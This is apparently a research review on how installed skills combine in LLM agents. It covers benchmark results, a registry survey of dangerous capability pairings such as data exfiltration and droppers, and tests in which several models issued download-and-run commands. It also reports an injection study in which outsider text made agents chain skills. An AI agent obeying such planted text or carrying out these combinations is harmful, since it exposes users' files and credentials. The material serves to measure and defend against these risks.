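The third cause is a crowded context, which has the strongest evidence. In *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 75 SkillsBench tasks three times each with two agents. They compared giving the agents no skills, the right skills for each task, and a full library of 196 skills in the prompt.

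| Skills in the prompt | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| - | - | - |
| None | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| All 196 | 29.3% | 38.7% |
| Three most similar to the task | 44.0% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by the researchers' planner | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| The right skills for the task | 51.1% | 48.4% |

GPT-5.2-Codex's pass rate was 21.8 points lower with the full library of 196 skills, which includes the right ones, than with the right skills alone. That is 49 fewer passes in 225 runs, far more than chance would produce. Gemini's pass rate was 9.7 points lower. Some of this loss may come from poor selection among the skills rather than from the length of the prompt, and the experiment can't separate the two.

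Adding a skill can therefore remove an ability the agent already had, contrary to the assumption behind the proof in *Runaway Reaction*. That assumption suits reachability, because installing another skill leaves the other skills' text and scripts in place. It fails for activation, because the new skill can change which skills the agent opens and which instructions it follows. An agent can then fail at a task that it does well with only some of the same skills, which complicates testing combinations.

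### Systems that plan the combination

If agents combine skills badly on their own, a separate planner might do better. Zhao and colleagues built SkillComposer, a planner that predicts an ordered list of skills for a task. A small network takes the task and the skill descriptions as input and picks one skill at a time, based partly on its earlier picks, until it predicts that the list should end. The researchers trained it on 9,872 examples, nearly all written by other models.

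SkillComposer beat the no-skill baseline by 23.1 points with GPT-5.2-Codex and 18.2 with Gemini. But loading the three skills most similar to the task did almost as well, trailing SkillComposer by three runs out of 225 for one agent and five for the other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that choosing the number and order of skills jointly mattered. According to the abstract, SkillComposer matches an upper bound, but that bound is a retrieval method restricted to the right skills. Loading the right set directly beat SkillComposer for both agents, by 5.8 and 4.4 points.

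*Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for planning. It introduces AgentSkillOS, a system that selects up to eight skills and arranges them in a graph in which each step depends on earlier ones. At each step, the agent receives a prompt that names the skill to use, lists the files that earlier steps produced and explains what later steps will need. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out the handoffs between steps itself.

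The researchers tested AgentSkillOS on 30 tasks that end in a finished product such as a slide deck, an animation or a web page. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the outputs of two systems at a time, in both orders, and a statistical model turned its preferences into scores. The model assumes that system i beats system j with probability

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

where β is a system's strength. The researchers then rescaled the strengths so that the best system scored 100 and the worst scored 0. With a library of 200 skills, the three AgentSkillOS planning strategies scored 100, 58.5 and 53.6, Claude Code with the whole library scored 24.3, and Claude Code with no skills scored 0. These are rankings, so 24.3 doesn't mean that the agent completed a quarter of the tasks.

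In the more informative comparison, Claude Code had the exact skills that each task's designers had in mind, but no plan. It still lost clearly to the best AgentSkillOS strategy, which had to find its own skills. So an agent with the right skills but no good plan may achieve much less than those skills allow, and a test that only installs the skills may underestimate them. These results call for caution because the best strategy's extra preparation and refinement stages may explain part of its advantage, and because Opus 4.5 both drew up the plans and judged the results.

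Planners tend to combine skills to cover the steps of a task. *SkillTrace* (2026), for instance, splits a request into requirements, assigns one main skill to each, and then adds the skills those depend on. This fits the chain described earlier, in which each skill improves its own step. A planner like this is unlikely to find an ability that no single requirement suggests.

Liu and colleagues instead had the agent attempt the task first, then rewrite the skills it found into new ones for that task. One task was to split a neural network's computation across several processes. The agent had found two relevant skills but loaded only one, and its code failed when more than one process was running. Neither skill contained the whole method. After a practice attempt, the agent wrote a new skill that combined the method for splitting the network from one with the method for custom gradients from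 the other, and the resulting code passed every test.

That is the closest any of these experiments comes to a useful emergent ability, but the agent also had a practice attempt. Across all tasks, this rewriting raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the hand-picked skills. Improving each skill separately, without knowledge of the task, raised it only to 42.0%. Kimi's pass rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% with the task-specific rewriting, perhaps because Kimi misjudged which skills were useful.

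### The missing single-skill conditions

None of the four main studies tested each skill alone on tasks that come with several skills, so their results can't be used to estimate an interaction effect. *SkillLens*, an anonymous submission, tested 226 skills individually but not in combination.

| Study | No skills | Each skill alone | Skills together |
| - | - | - | - |
| SkillsBench | Yes | No | Yes |
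| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| AgentSkillOS | Yes | No | Yes |
| SkillLens | Yes | Yes | No |

Single-skill results from SkillLens can't be compared with combined-skill results from other studies, because SkillLens writes new tasks for each skill from the skill's own documentation. Its main score also counts any loss as zero before averaging, so it doesn't distinguish a skill that makes the agent worse on a task from one that has no effect. SkillsBench results are hard to compare across papers too. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the current 87-task version shares only 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of the shared tasks have changed.

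Without results for each skill alone, the interaction effect is almost entirely unknown. Suppose a task has two skills, and agents pass it 34.4% of the time with neither and 53.4% with both, which are the averages for SkillsBench tasks with two or three skills. If skill A alone gives 53.4% and skill B alone gives no improvement, the interaction effect is zero. If neither skill helps alone, it is +19.0 points. If each skill alone gives the full gain, it is −19.0 points. The published results fit all three cases equally well, and only the second would suggest an emergent ability.

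*Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) includes a small experiment comparing three separate skills (locating a bug, editing the code and testing the fix) with a pipeline that used them in sequence. Gemma 4 27B attempted three bugs three times each. On the hardest, a race condition, the pipeline scored 0.167 below the individual skills, perhaps because mistakes in the early stages misled the later ones. However, each skill was scored on its own part of the job, so the comparison does not measure how combining the skills affects completion of the whole repair, and three attempts per bug are too few to rely on.

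*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) uses tasks with one to seven skills, but keeps each task's set of skills fixed and varies how they are configured and organised. *Skill Roulette* (2026) puts several tasks into one prompt and records whether the agent invokes each of four relevant skills, so it measures activation but not task success. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a planned comparison of no skill, a hand-picked skill and an installed library, each with and without memory from earlier work.

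Testing each skill alone on the 43 SkillsBench tasks that have two or three skills, with the same 18 pairings and three attempts, would add between 4,644 and 6,966 missing runs to the 9,396 the benchmark already contains. With 54 runs per condition, the estimate for a single two-skill task could be wrong by about 27 points in either direction, but an average over a few dozen such tasks would be precise enough to show whether useful skills usually add up, overlap or reinforce one another.

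## How often skills in a public registry form a prohibited combination

Wang and colleagues built a framework, SkillReact, to estimate how often unrelated skills in a public registry combine into something dangerous. The experiments on ordinary tasks can't show this, because people picked those skills to suit each task. SkillReact labels each skill with the powers it appears to give an agent, then counts the pairs in which both skills pass a check alone but fail it together. A theorem the researchers cite proves that such pairs can exist, but not that they are common. The program flagged 22.25% of the pairs. After a human checked a sample, the researchers estimated that about 4% of pairs pose a real risk, but this estimate depends on an assumption they did not test.

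### Eight labels and ten combinations

The skills come from ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues tried to download all 5,128 entries their crawler found and got 1,520. Many of the failures seem to have come from faults in the crawler, such as mishandling author names that contain hyphens. Of the 286 failed downloads they logged, 269 worked on a later attempt. But they didn't log about 3,300 others, so the missing skills may differ from the ones they studied. The sample is also small compared with ClawHub's size in June 2026, which Li and colleagues put at more than 65,000 skills.

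A program searches each skill's instructions and code for fixed text patterns and assigns up to eight labels. The labels cover reading files, writing files, sending data out over the network, accepting incoming connections, reading environment variables (settings that often include keys and passwords), starting other programs, using credentials, and reading system information. A match in either the code or the instructions is enough, so a skill gets the outgoing-network label if its code contains a web address or its instructions contain a phrase such as "call an API". Wang and colleagues made the patterns broad to miss as little as possible, and accepted that many labels would be false.

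They then defined ten prohibited combinations of labels, drawing on earlier lists of threats to skills and on studies of Android apps. The last column of the table shows the result of the human check described below.

| Combination | Labels required | Flagged pairs | Judged valid, out of 20 |
| - | - | - | - |
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment, send out | 17,808 | 5 |
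| Credential theft | Credentials, send out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Credentials, read files, send out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | System information, send out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Send out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Credentials, send out, start programs | 779 | 2 |
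| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The check for a single skill uses the same ten combinations. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 (57.2%) had all the labels for at least one combination, and the other 651 passed. Those 651 skills form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. A pair is flagged if the two skills' labels together complete a combination. This was true of 47,075 pairs, or 22.25% (95% interval 19.98% to 24.61%).

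These counts are mostly products of two group sizes. No skill that passes alone can both read files and send data out, so readers and senders are separate groups, and every reader forms a flagged pair with every sender. The published figures fit only 212 senders and 159 readers (212 × 159 = 33,708). Only 14 of the 651 skills can start other programs, and the last five rows of the table all depend on them. The 47,075 flagged pairs therefore represent far fewer separate discoveries. Wang and colleagues allow for this by resampling skills, not pairs, when they calculate the interval.

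If a set of skills that each pass alone completes any of the ten prohibited combinations, some pair within the set already completes one, because seven of the combinations require only two labels and each of the other three contains one of those seven. Wang and colleagues say that sets of three or more skills could produce further candidates, and with other rules they could. With these ten, a larger set can complete more combinations than its pairs do, but at least one of those pairs would already be flagged. The survey therefore provides no evidence about dangers that need three skills at once.

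The strictness of the single-skill check matters too. The 1,520 skills form about 1.15 million pairs, and in 82% of them at least one skill fails the check on its own. The label counts imply that 534 skills can each read files and send data out. A user who installs ClawHub skills without checking them is more likely to get a prohibited combination from a single skill than from two individually harmless ones.

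### The human check of 200 matches

A pair of skills can complete several combinations, so Wang and colleagues checked matches, each of which is one pair completing one combination. The 47,075 flagged pairs produce 78,878 matches. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 matches for each combination, 200 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged each one, and a human then made the final decision after seeing both skills' instructions, the text that had triggered the labels, and the models' verdicts.

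A match counted as valid if both skills really had the required capabilities and the harm was plausible. It was a false positive if a capability label was wrong, for example because the only sign of network access was a line of documentation. It was benign in context if the labels were right but no plausible workflow led to the harm.

The human judged 39 of the 200 valid. Since some combinations are far more common than others, the overall estimate weights each one by its share of all matches:

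V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₀v₁₀

Here w is a combination's share of the 78,878 matches and v is the fraction of its 20 sampled matches that the human judged valid. Data exfiltration accounts for 42.7% of the matches, and 10% of its sampled matches were valid, so it adds 4.3 percentage points to the total. The ten terms sum to an estimated 18.2% of matches being valid, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

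This figure depends heavily on the most common combination. If the human reviewer had judged four of the 20 data exfiltration matches valid instead of two, the overall rate would have been about 22.5%.

Another concern is whether the human judged independently. The two models agreed on 159 matches, calling 16 valid and 143 not valid, and the human upheld all of those verdicts. That could mean the models are accurate when they agree, or that the human tended to defer to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the lack of a second auditor. The human settled the other 41 matches and judged 23 of them valid. Depending on those judgments, the unweighted rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 28.5%. Having a second person judge the same matches without seeing the models' verdicts would be an easy and useful test.

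### From matches to pairs

The 18.2% is the share of matches that are valid. To estimate the share of pairs that form a dangerous combination, we can multiply it by the 22.25% of pairs that were flagged, which gives 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs. This assumes that flagged pairs are valid at the same rate as matches. The assumption can't be checked with this sample, because the auditor judged almost every sampled pair against only one of the combinations it matched.

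An example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose ten pairs are flagged, five completing one combination each and five completing three each, and six of the 20 matches (30%) are valid. If the six valid matches belong to six different pairs, 60% of the flagged pairs are dangerous, but if they belong to two pairs with three matches each, only 20% are.

Valid matches probably cluster to some extent, because a pair that really completes the lethal trifecta also completes data exfiltration and credential theft, and so contributes three. Wang and colleagues therefore decline to call 4.05% a lower bound.

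There can't be more dangerous pairs than valid matches, because every dangerous pair has at least one valid match. An estimated 14,356 matches are valid, which would cap the share of dangerous pairs at 6.78% of all 211,575 pairs. This cap is uncertain because the 14,356 is projected from a sample. It would be about 4% if the true validity rate were at the bottom of its interval (11.3%) and about 10% if it were at the top (27.4%).

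### What the weak labels do to the estimate

To test the labels themselves, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 of the skills again and compared its labels with the program's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The mean over the eight labels was 0.169. If each labeller gave a label to half of the skills, they would agree on 50% of the skills by chance, and on about 58% with a kappa of 0.169.

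| Label | Kappa | Change in share of pairs flagged if the label is dropped |
| - | - | - |
| Send out | 0.50 | −20.6 points |
| Read files | 0.03 | −9.8 points |
| Read environment | 0.23 | +0.5 points |
| Credentials | 0.20 | +0.1 points |
| Write files | 0.17 | +0.1 points |
| Accept connections | 0.15 | 0.0 points |
| Start programs | 0.13 | −0.1 points |
| System information | −0.06 | −0.3 points |

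(The small increases occur because dropping a label lets more skills pass alone, which changes the set of pairs.)

Wang and colleagues correctly point out that the label with the greatest effect, sending data out, is also the most reliable. But the label with the second greatest effect, file reading, had barely better than chance agreement with Claude. Data exfiltration, which depends on both labels, accounts for 71.6% of flagged pairs, and the human judged only 2 of its 20 sampled matches valid. One skill wrongly labelled as a file reader can add as many as 212 flagged pairs, one for each skill that sends data out.

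Some of the errors come from negation. In 9.2% of the passages that triggered a label, a negating word appeared within 40 characters, as in "no API keys needed". For the label for starting programs, the share was 26.4%.

The human check corrects for false labels in the flagged pairs, so labeling errors only partly affect the 18.2%. But the auditor saw only flagged pairs and couldn't find dangerous pairs that the program missed. False labels can also hide pairs, because a skill that fails on its own due to a wrong label is excluded from the 651, along with every pair it could have formed. The 22.25% is therefore an upper bound only for pairs of those 651 skills, and only if the text patterns miss nothing.

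### Whether models act on flagged pairs

Wang and colleagues next tested whether models would use the flagged combinations. They ran Claude models in Claude Code with shell and file-reading access and permission prompts turned off, and recorded the commands the models issued.

The first test gave the models short descriptions of two capabilities instead of real skills. The three Claude models attempted the prohibited action in 17 of 81 trials. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 10 of its 27 trials, Haiku 4.5 in 4, and Opus 4 (since retired by Anthropic) in 3. None of the 27 trials that relied on hidden instructions succeeded.

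The second test gave each model the full text of real skills, in 13 pairs that complete the dropper combination, with a direct request to download a program and run it. All 13 pairs include the same popular note-taking skill. Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and issued both steps in 36. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4 did neither in nine matched trials each. Sonnet was the most willing of the three in the first test but refused every time in the second, so it is hard to call a model simply cautious or not.

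They then repeated the second test on three of the pairs, with stricter isolation from the user's own settings, and added Opus 4.7 and six models from other companies. They ran nine trials per model.

| Model | Neither step | Download only | Both steps |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 7 | 1 | 1 |
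| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The Claude rows count commands the model issued. The other six models had no tools, so their rows count replies that went along with the request. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but within each one, results for the same request range from full compliance to near-total refusal.

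### The control with no skills

The models might have done the same without the pair of skills, so these results don't show that the pair caused the behavior. Wang and colleagues tested this with the six non-Claude models by changing only the skills in the system prompt. They ran 18 trials in each condition.

| Skills in the prompt | Complied, out of 18 |
| - | - |
| None | 17 |
| Note-taking skill alone | 12 |
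| Its partner alone | 11 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 |
| The matching pair | 11 |

The models complied most often with no skills, and no more often with the matching pair than with an unrelated one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explicit request and the model's disposition mostly determined the result, which seems right for this request. Adding any skill appears to have made the models somewhat less compliant, but with three runs per model and condition, even the gap between 17 and 11 is only suggestive.

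The interaction effect for these figures is 11/18 − 12/18 − 11/18 + 17/18 = 5/18, or about 0.28. One skill lowered compliance by about a third and adding the second barely lowered it further, so the formula counts the missing second drop as a gain. A tester who reported only the interaction effect would make this pair look dangerous, even though the models complied less often with both skills installed than with none.

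The control can't detect a new ability, because the request didn't require one. The user explicitly asked for the harmful action, and a model needs no skill to write a reply that agrees to it. Even in the Claude tests, the shell gave the agent everything the task required. The experiment therefore measured willingness, and it doesn't show whether a pair of skills would give new abilities to an agent without a shell. Haiku 4.5, the Claude model that complied most, wasn't included in the control, and Wang and colleagues don't assume that the result applies to it.

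The pair did matter in the capability-flow tests by Xie and colleagues, where the request described an ordinary task. The two results are compatible because a combination can supply a missing piece in an ordinary task yet add nothing when the request already states the harm.

The registry count has a related limit, because SkillReact's labels describe what the skills provide, not what the agent can already do without them. The 4.05% estimates how often two packages together supply the capabilities needed for a harm. It also estimates how often they create an emergent ability only if the agent has no other access to files or the network.

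### Later tests and real installations

No published study appears to have repeated the human check or the no-skill control on stronger models. The closest later work, by Li and colleagues in October 2026, used models of about the same generation (Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1). As a baseline for their own method, they linked skills by matching risk labels, much as SkillReact does, which produced 829,462 links among 1,062 popular skills that ClawHub had marked clean. They tested 500 of these links, chosen at random, with GLM-5.1 in three agent programs. In each test, they placed an outsider's text where the first skill would read it and recorded whether the agent then ran the second.

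The attack worked in 16.5% of the 1,500 trials. The similarity to SkillReact's 18.2% is a coincidence, because Li and colleagues measured what an agent did under attack, while the human in SkillReact judged whether a harm was plausible. With the same model and links, the rate varied by agent program, from 40.8% in Hermes to 1.6% in OpenCode.

Li and colleagues' stricter method, which applies their four conditions for a handoff, kept only 13 chains among the same 1,062 skills, and all 13 worked in at least one agent program. The search limits how many links and chains it keeps, so 13 isn't a complete count. Still, the gap between hundreds of thousands of links and 13 chains shows how much a frequency estimate depends on what counts as a combination.

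The number of prohibited combinations also depends on how individual skills are checked. Of the 612 chains that Li and colleagues found in their full set of clean skills, only 84 consisted entirely of skills that a separate scanner from Cisco rated safe. Another 522 included at least one skill that the scanner rated unsafe, although ClawHub had passed it.

All these figures give every pair in a registry equal weight, but users don't install skills at random. The note-taking skill in the dropper tests had 1,302 installations. Of the 62 possible partners for which ClawHub published installation counts, only five had 50 or more. Most of the flagged pairs that include the note-taking skill have probably never been installed in the same agent.

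Yan and colleagues reconstructed which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories and estimated that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another that does the same job. The share was 37% in projects that had copied a whole collection of skills and 19% elsewhere. They didn't check for prohibited combinations, but running SkillReact's ten rules over those repositories would show how often skills that people keep together form one. This would still miss many personal skills and plugins, which rarely appear in public repositories.

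### A check at installation

Wang and colleagues propose a checker that runs whenever a user installs a skill. Its first mode pools the labels of all installed skills and checks whether the new one completes a prohibited combination that the others did not already form. If it does, the checker blocks the installation when the combination is rated critical, as credential theft and the dropper are, and otherwise warns the user. The second mode lists each existing skill that would form a prohibited pair with the new one, along with the text that triggered the labels, so that a person can judge. Both modes take less than a millisecond because they only compare stored labels.

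The checker finds every combination on its list if the labels are correct, but it can't find a harm that isn't among the ten. Any labelling error carries over into its results.

False alarms would be frequent. About a third of the 651 skills send data out, and judging by the pair counts, about another third have a label that is prohibited alongside sending. A user who installed five of the 651 at random would have an almost three in four chance of getting at least one of each kind, and one who installed ten would almost always get both. If only about one match in five is valid, most of these alarms would be wrong, and users would probably learn to dismiss them. The blocking rule would go further, blocking 13,568 of the 211,575 pairs for credential theft alone, although the human judged only 5 of 20 sampled matches valid.

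The first mode can also miss later combinations. Once any installed skills have completed data exfiltration, a later skill that completes it again triggers no alarm, because the pooled labels already contain the combination. Installing one skill that both reads files and sends data out, as 534 in the sample do, would permanently disable that warning. The second mode would still list new pairs, so the two modes need to run together.

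Since most flagged pairs join access to data with access to the network, Wang and colleagues suggest that isolating those capabilities may work better than detecting the pairs. An agent program could ask the user to confirm before it passes data from a file-reading skill to an unrelated skill with network access. Users whose flagged skills never interact wouldn't see the prompt.

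## Why testing every combination is out of reach

SkillReact covered every pair of its 651 skills because it only compared labels, without running an agent. Finding out what an agent does with a pair requires running it, and the number of runs grows much faster than the number of skills. Running every combination is practical for the dozen skills in one agent, but not for a whole registry.

### Counting the combinations

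The earlier count of 211,575 pairs divides 651 × 650 by 2 because choosing A and then B gives the same pair as choosing B and then A. In general, the number of sets of k skills that one can choose from n is

C(n, k) = n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) / k!

where k! (k factorial) is the number of orders in which k skills can be arranged. When k is small, this is close to nᵏ / k!, so doubling the number of skills gives about four times as many pairs, eight times as many triples and sixteen times as many sets of four.

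Suppose a tester runs each combination ten times and each run takes one minute. The table gives the number of combinations and, in brackets, how long one machine would need.

| Skills | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
| - | - | - | - |
| 12 | 66 (11 hours) | 220 (37 hours) | 495 (3.4 days) |
| 651 | 211,575 (4 years) | 45,770,725 (870 years) | 7,414,857,450 (141,000 years) |
| 40,000 | 799,980,000 (15,200 years) | 10.7 trillion (203 million years) | 107 quadrillion (2 trillion years) |

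A thousand machines could test every pair of 651 skills in a day and a half. Testing every set of three would take them almost a year, and testing every set of four would take 141 years.

The last row is about the size of one marketplace in early 2026. *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) counted 40,285 skills on skills.sh on 5 February, up from 2,179 twenty days earlier. The number of skills had grown about 18-fold and the number of pairs about 342-fold. Nearly half the listings shared a name with another listing, so a tester could probably skip many near-duplicates. But even 20,000 skills would form about 200 million pairs, which would take 3,800 years of machine time to test.

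Registries have since grown well beyond this. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, crawled 85,130 skills on ClawHub and reported that another site, SkillsMP, indexed more than four million skill files. Four million skills form about 8 trillion pairs.

Cost can limit even how many individual skills researchers scan. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers a sample of 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub, partly because, according to the researchers, scanning every listing would be expensive. That sample alone contains almost 20 million possible pairs.

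All these counts are for sets of a fixed size. If a set can have any size, n skills form 2ⁿ sets, including the empty one. That is 4,096 sets for 12 skills and a number with 196 digits for 651. *SkillFuzz* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which searches for troublesome combinations, capped sets at five skills. Its library of 196 skills still allows about 2.35 billion sets before it drops the skills unrelated to a task.

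### Orders, requests, models and updates

The times in the table assume one request, one model and one order of use. A pair has two possible orders, and a triple has six. Testing every order with ten requests and five models would take about 400 machine-years for the pairs of 651 skills and about 261,000 for the triples. The numbers of requests and models are invented, but they aren't unreasonably large. Xie and colleagues needed 150 cases to test one mechanism, and their results for the same skills varied widely between models. Hu and colleagues warn marketplace operators that testing a combination on one agent doesn't protect the users of another.

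Ten runs per combination are also too few. Suppose an agent produces some harmful outcome in 1% of its runs whichever skills it has. The outcome would appear at least once in ten runs for 9.6% of pairs, so a test of all 211,575 pairs would flag about 20,000 that have no effect on it. A pair that raises the rate to 5% would still have a 60% chance of showing no harmful outcome in ten runs. The tester would have to rerun the flagged pairs many more times and would still miss most of the weaker effects.

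To calculate an interaction effect, a tester also needs results with one skill and with no skills. These add very little machine time because every pair that includes a given skill can use the same single-skill result. For one request and one model, they add 652 conditions, or about four and a half days.

Results also go out of date when models or skills change. After Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4, Wang and colleagues repeated part of their tests on a newer model. When a developer updates one of the 651 skills, the tester has to repeat 650 pairs, which takes four and a half days, and 210,925 triples, which takes four years. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found 2,042 software engineering skills on four marketplaces whose last update was in January 2026, with higher numbers overall in the months up to May. These counts leave out any earlier updates to the same skills, so the true number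 of updates was probably higher.

New skills add combinations faster than anyone could test them. ClawHub had 65,175 listings on 22 June 2026 and 68,096 on 14 July, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). New listings had already peaked in March, but the net growth over those 22 days still added about 195 million pairs. Testing those pairs as fast as they appeared, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 61,000 machines running day and night.

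Even the number of skills at a given time is uncertain. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed 33,399 listings on ClawHub for March, while *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports 48,682 skills collected from the registry's public mirror in the same month. The second figure gives more than twice as many pairs to test as the first.

### What is still feasible

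A static rule compares stored facts about skills without running them, which takes so little compute that the rule can cover every pair in a large registry. A program that compares a million pairs of labels per second would check all 800 million pairs in a 40,000-skill registry in about 13 minutes.

The program doesn't need to compare every pair of skills, because SkillReact describes each skill with eight labels that are either present or absent. This allows at most 2⁸ = 256 label profiles, however many skills the registry holds, and two skills with the same profile behave identically under the rule. The program therefore compares at most 32,896 pairs of profiles, or about 2.8 million triples, and then counts how many skills have each profile.

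This takes little work because the rule ignores nearly everything about a skill. More detailed labels would distinguish skills better, but each additional yes-or-no label doubles the number of possible profiles. With 30 labels there could be about a billion profiles, and most skills in a registry might have a unique one.

Live testing is feasible for one agent's skills. An agent with 12 installed skills has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and running the ten-run test on all of them would take one machine two days. Testing all 4,096 subsets would take 28 days, or about seven hours on 100 machines. With 20 skills, the pairs and triples would still take one machine only about nine days, but all the subsets would take 20 years. Test designs that cover many combinations in each run can reduce these times further.

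### The monotone shortcut

A model is called monotone if adding a skill never removes an ability. In such a model, a tester doesn't have to go through the subsets, because an agent with all the skills can do whatever it could do with only some of them.

Suppose a check of all 12 installed skills together shows that the agent can't send private files to an outsider. If the agent could do so with a smaller set, such as skills 3 and 7, it would still be able to after the other ten were added, and the check would have found it. One check of the full set therefore rules out the ability for all 4,096 subsets.

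The install-time checker that Wang and colleagues propose works this way in its first mode. Adding a skill can add labels to the pool but can't remove any. Checking the pool takes at most 80 lookups (ten combinations times eight labels), whether the user has 12 skills or 1,200.

The shortcut is less useful when the check finds the ability, because the result doesn't show which skills are responsible. The full set might contain one dangerous pair or several, or the ability might need all 12 skills. A user who wants to keep most of the skills has to find out which ones produce the ability.

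In a monotone model, 12 more checks are enough to find one responsible set. The tester removes the skills one at a time, putting a skill back only if the ability disappears without it. Every skill that remains is necessary. Removing it from a larger set destroyed the ability, so removing it from the final set must do so too.

There may be other responsible sets. If skills 1 and 2 together give the ability, and so do skills 3 and 4, the procedure finds only one of these pairs, and uninstalling skill 1 may not solve the problem. Twelve skills could contain as many as 924 different responsible sets, none of which contains another, and finding them all could take far more than 12 checks. A user who only wants a safe agent can uninstall one skill from the set the procedure found, check all the remaining skills together, and repeat until the check passes.

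### Where the shortcut fails

Live agents aren't monotone, since adding skills can make an agent fail at things it did well before, as the experiments on ordinary tasks showed. In a safety test, this interference can hide a danger. Suppose an agent with only two skills installed completes a harmful chain in 81% of runs, but ten more skills distract it so much that it uses both of the original two in only 5% of runs. The full set then causes harm in about 4% of runs, and a ten-run test would miss it about two times in three. If the user later uninstalled the ten distracting skills, the agent would become more dangerous, even though its remaining skills were all part of the set that passed.

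An agent's context window is also limited. This matters little for a typical set of 12 skills. The main files that Ling, Zhong and Huang measured had a mean length of 1,895 tokens, so 12 of them would take up about 23,000 tokens, though one outlier had 116,239. But nobody could apply the shortcut to a whole registry by installing it in one agent. The main files of 651 skills of average length come to about 1.2 million tokens. At the standard's estimate of 100 tokens each, the names and descriptions of 40,000 skills would take up 4 million tokens before the agent opened any of them.

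The order in which an agent uses skills can matter too. A reviewing skill's favorable verdict can influence an installation only if it comes before the agent decides, and a skill can retrieve a saved password only after another has saved it. An agent can use twelve skills in 479,001,600 different orders, and a test of the full set covers only a few of them. SkillReact and SkillFuzz record only which skills are in a combination, so they can't show how much order matters in practice.

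The shortcut also can't cover skills that no one has written yet. When a user with 12 skills installs a thirteenth, the number of subsets doubles to 8,192, and the earlier check covers none of the 4,096 that include the new skill. In a monotone model, one check of all 13 skills would cover them, but the user has to repeat that check after each installation or update, since a changed skill is in effect a new one.

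### A fixed set and an open registry

A complete check depends mostly on having a fixed set of skills. The operator of a single agent can list its skills, so the possible combinations are finite. If the list is short enough, the operator can test every pair and triple with the agent's actual model and requests.

Writing down 12 names isn't enough to keep the list fixed. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analyzed 1.43 million skills and found that about 59% shared a name with at least one other skill. Few declared a version. About 9% depended on other skills, 15% on software packages and 22% on outside services. An operator therefore needs exact copies of the skills and everything they depend on, and has to repeat the test when any of these changes. An outside service can't be kept fixed this way, because its owner can change what it returns without changing the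 skill.

ClawHub is an open registry, so a test of every pair of its skills would become incomplete as soon as someone listed a new one. The registry's maintainers would also have to consider every combination users might install, while an operator needs to consider only their own set.

In an open registry, new skills may also come from people who want a dangerous combination to exist. *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, February 2026) reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. Someone could look up which skills are popular, work out what they lack to cause a particular harm, and publish a harmless-looking skill that supplies it. The new skill might pass a check on its own, and earlier tests of every existing combination would not have included it.

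## Sampling combinations and what a clean sample proves

A tester who can't run every combination of skills can run some of them and reason about the rest. One approach is to choose tests so that every pair of skills appears together in at least one. Another is to draw combinations at random and, if none fail, calculate how common failures could still be. Both work well for some purposes, but agents often break the assumptions they depend on.

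### How many factors a software failure needs

In software testing, a factor is anything that can vary, and its settings are the values it can take. A failure's interaction strength is the number of factors that must have particular settings at once for it to appear. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the time is 20 minutes, a failure of strength two. In this report, each skill is a factor with two settings, present and absent, and the strength of an effect is the number of skills that must be present together.

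If no failure needs more than t factors to trigger it, a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for every t factors will trigger all the failures. To find a realistic value of t, Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from a data system that NASA was developing and compared them with earlier findings. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. The researchers concluded that testing all combinations of four to six factors might be nearly as good as testing everything.

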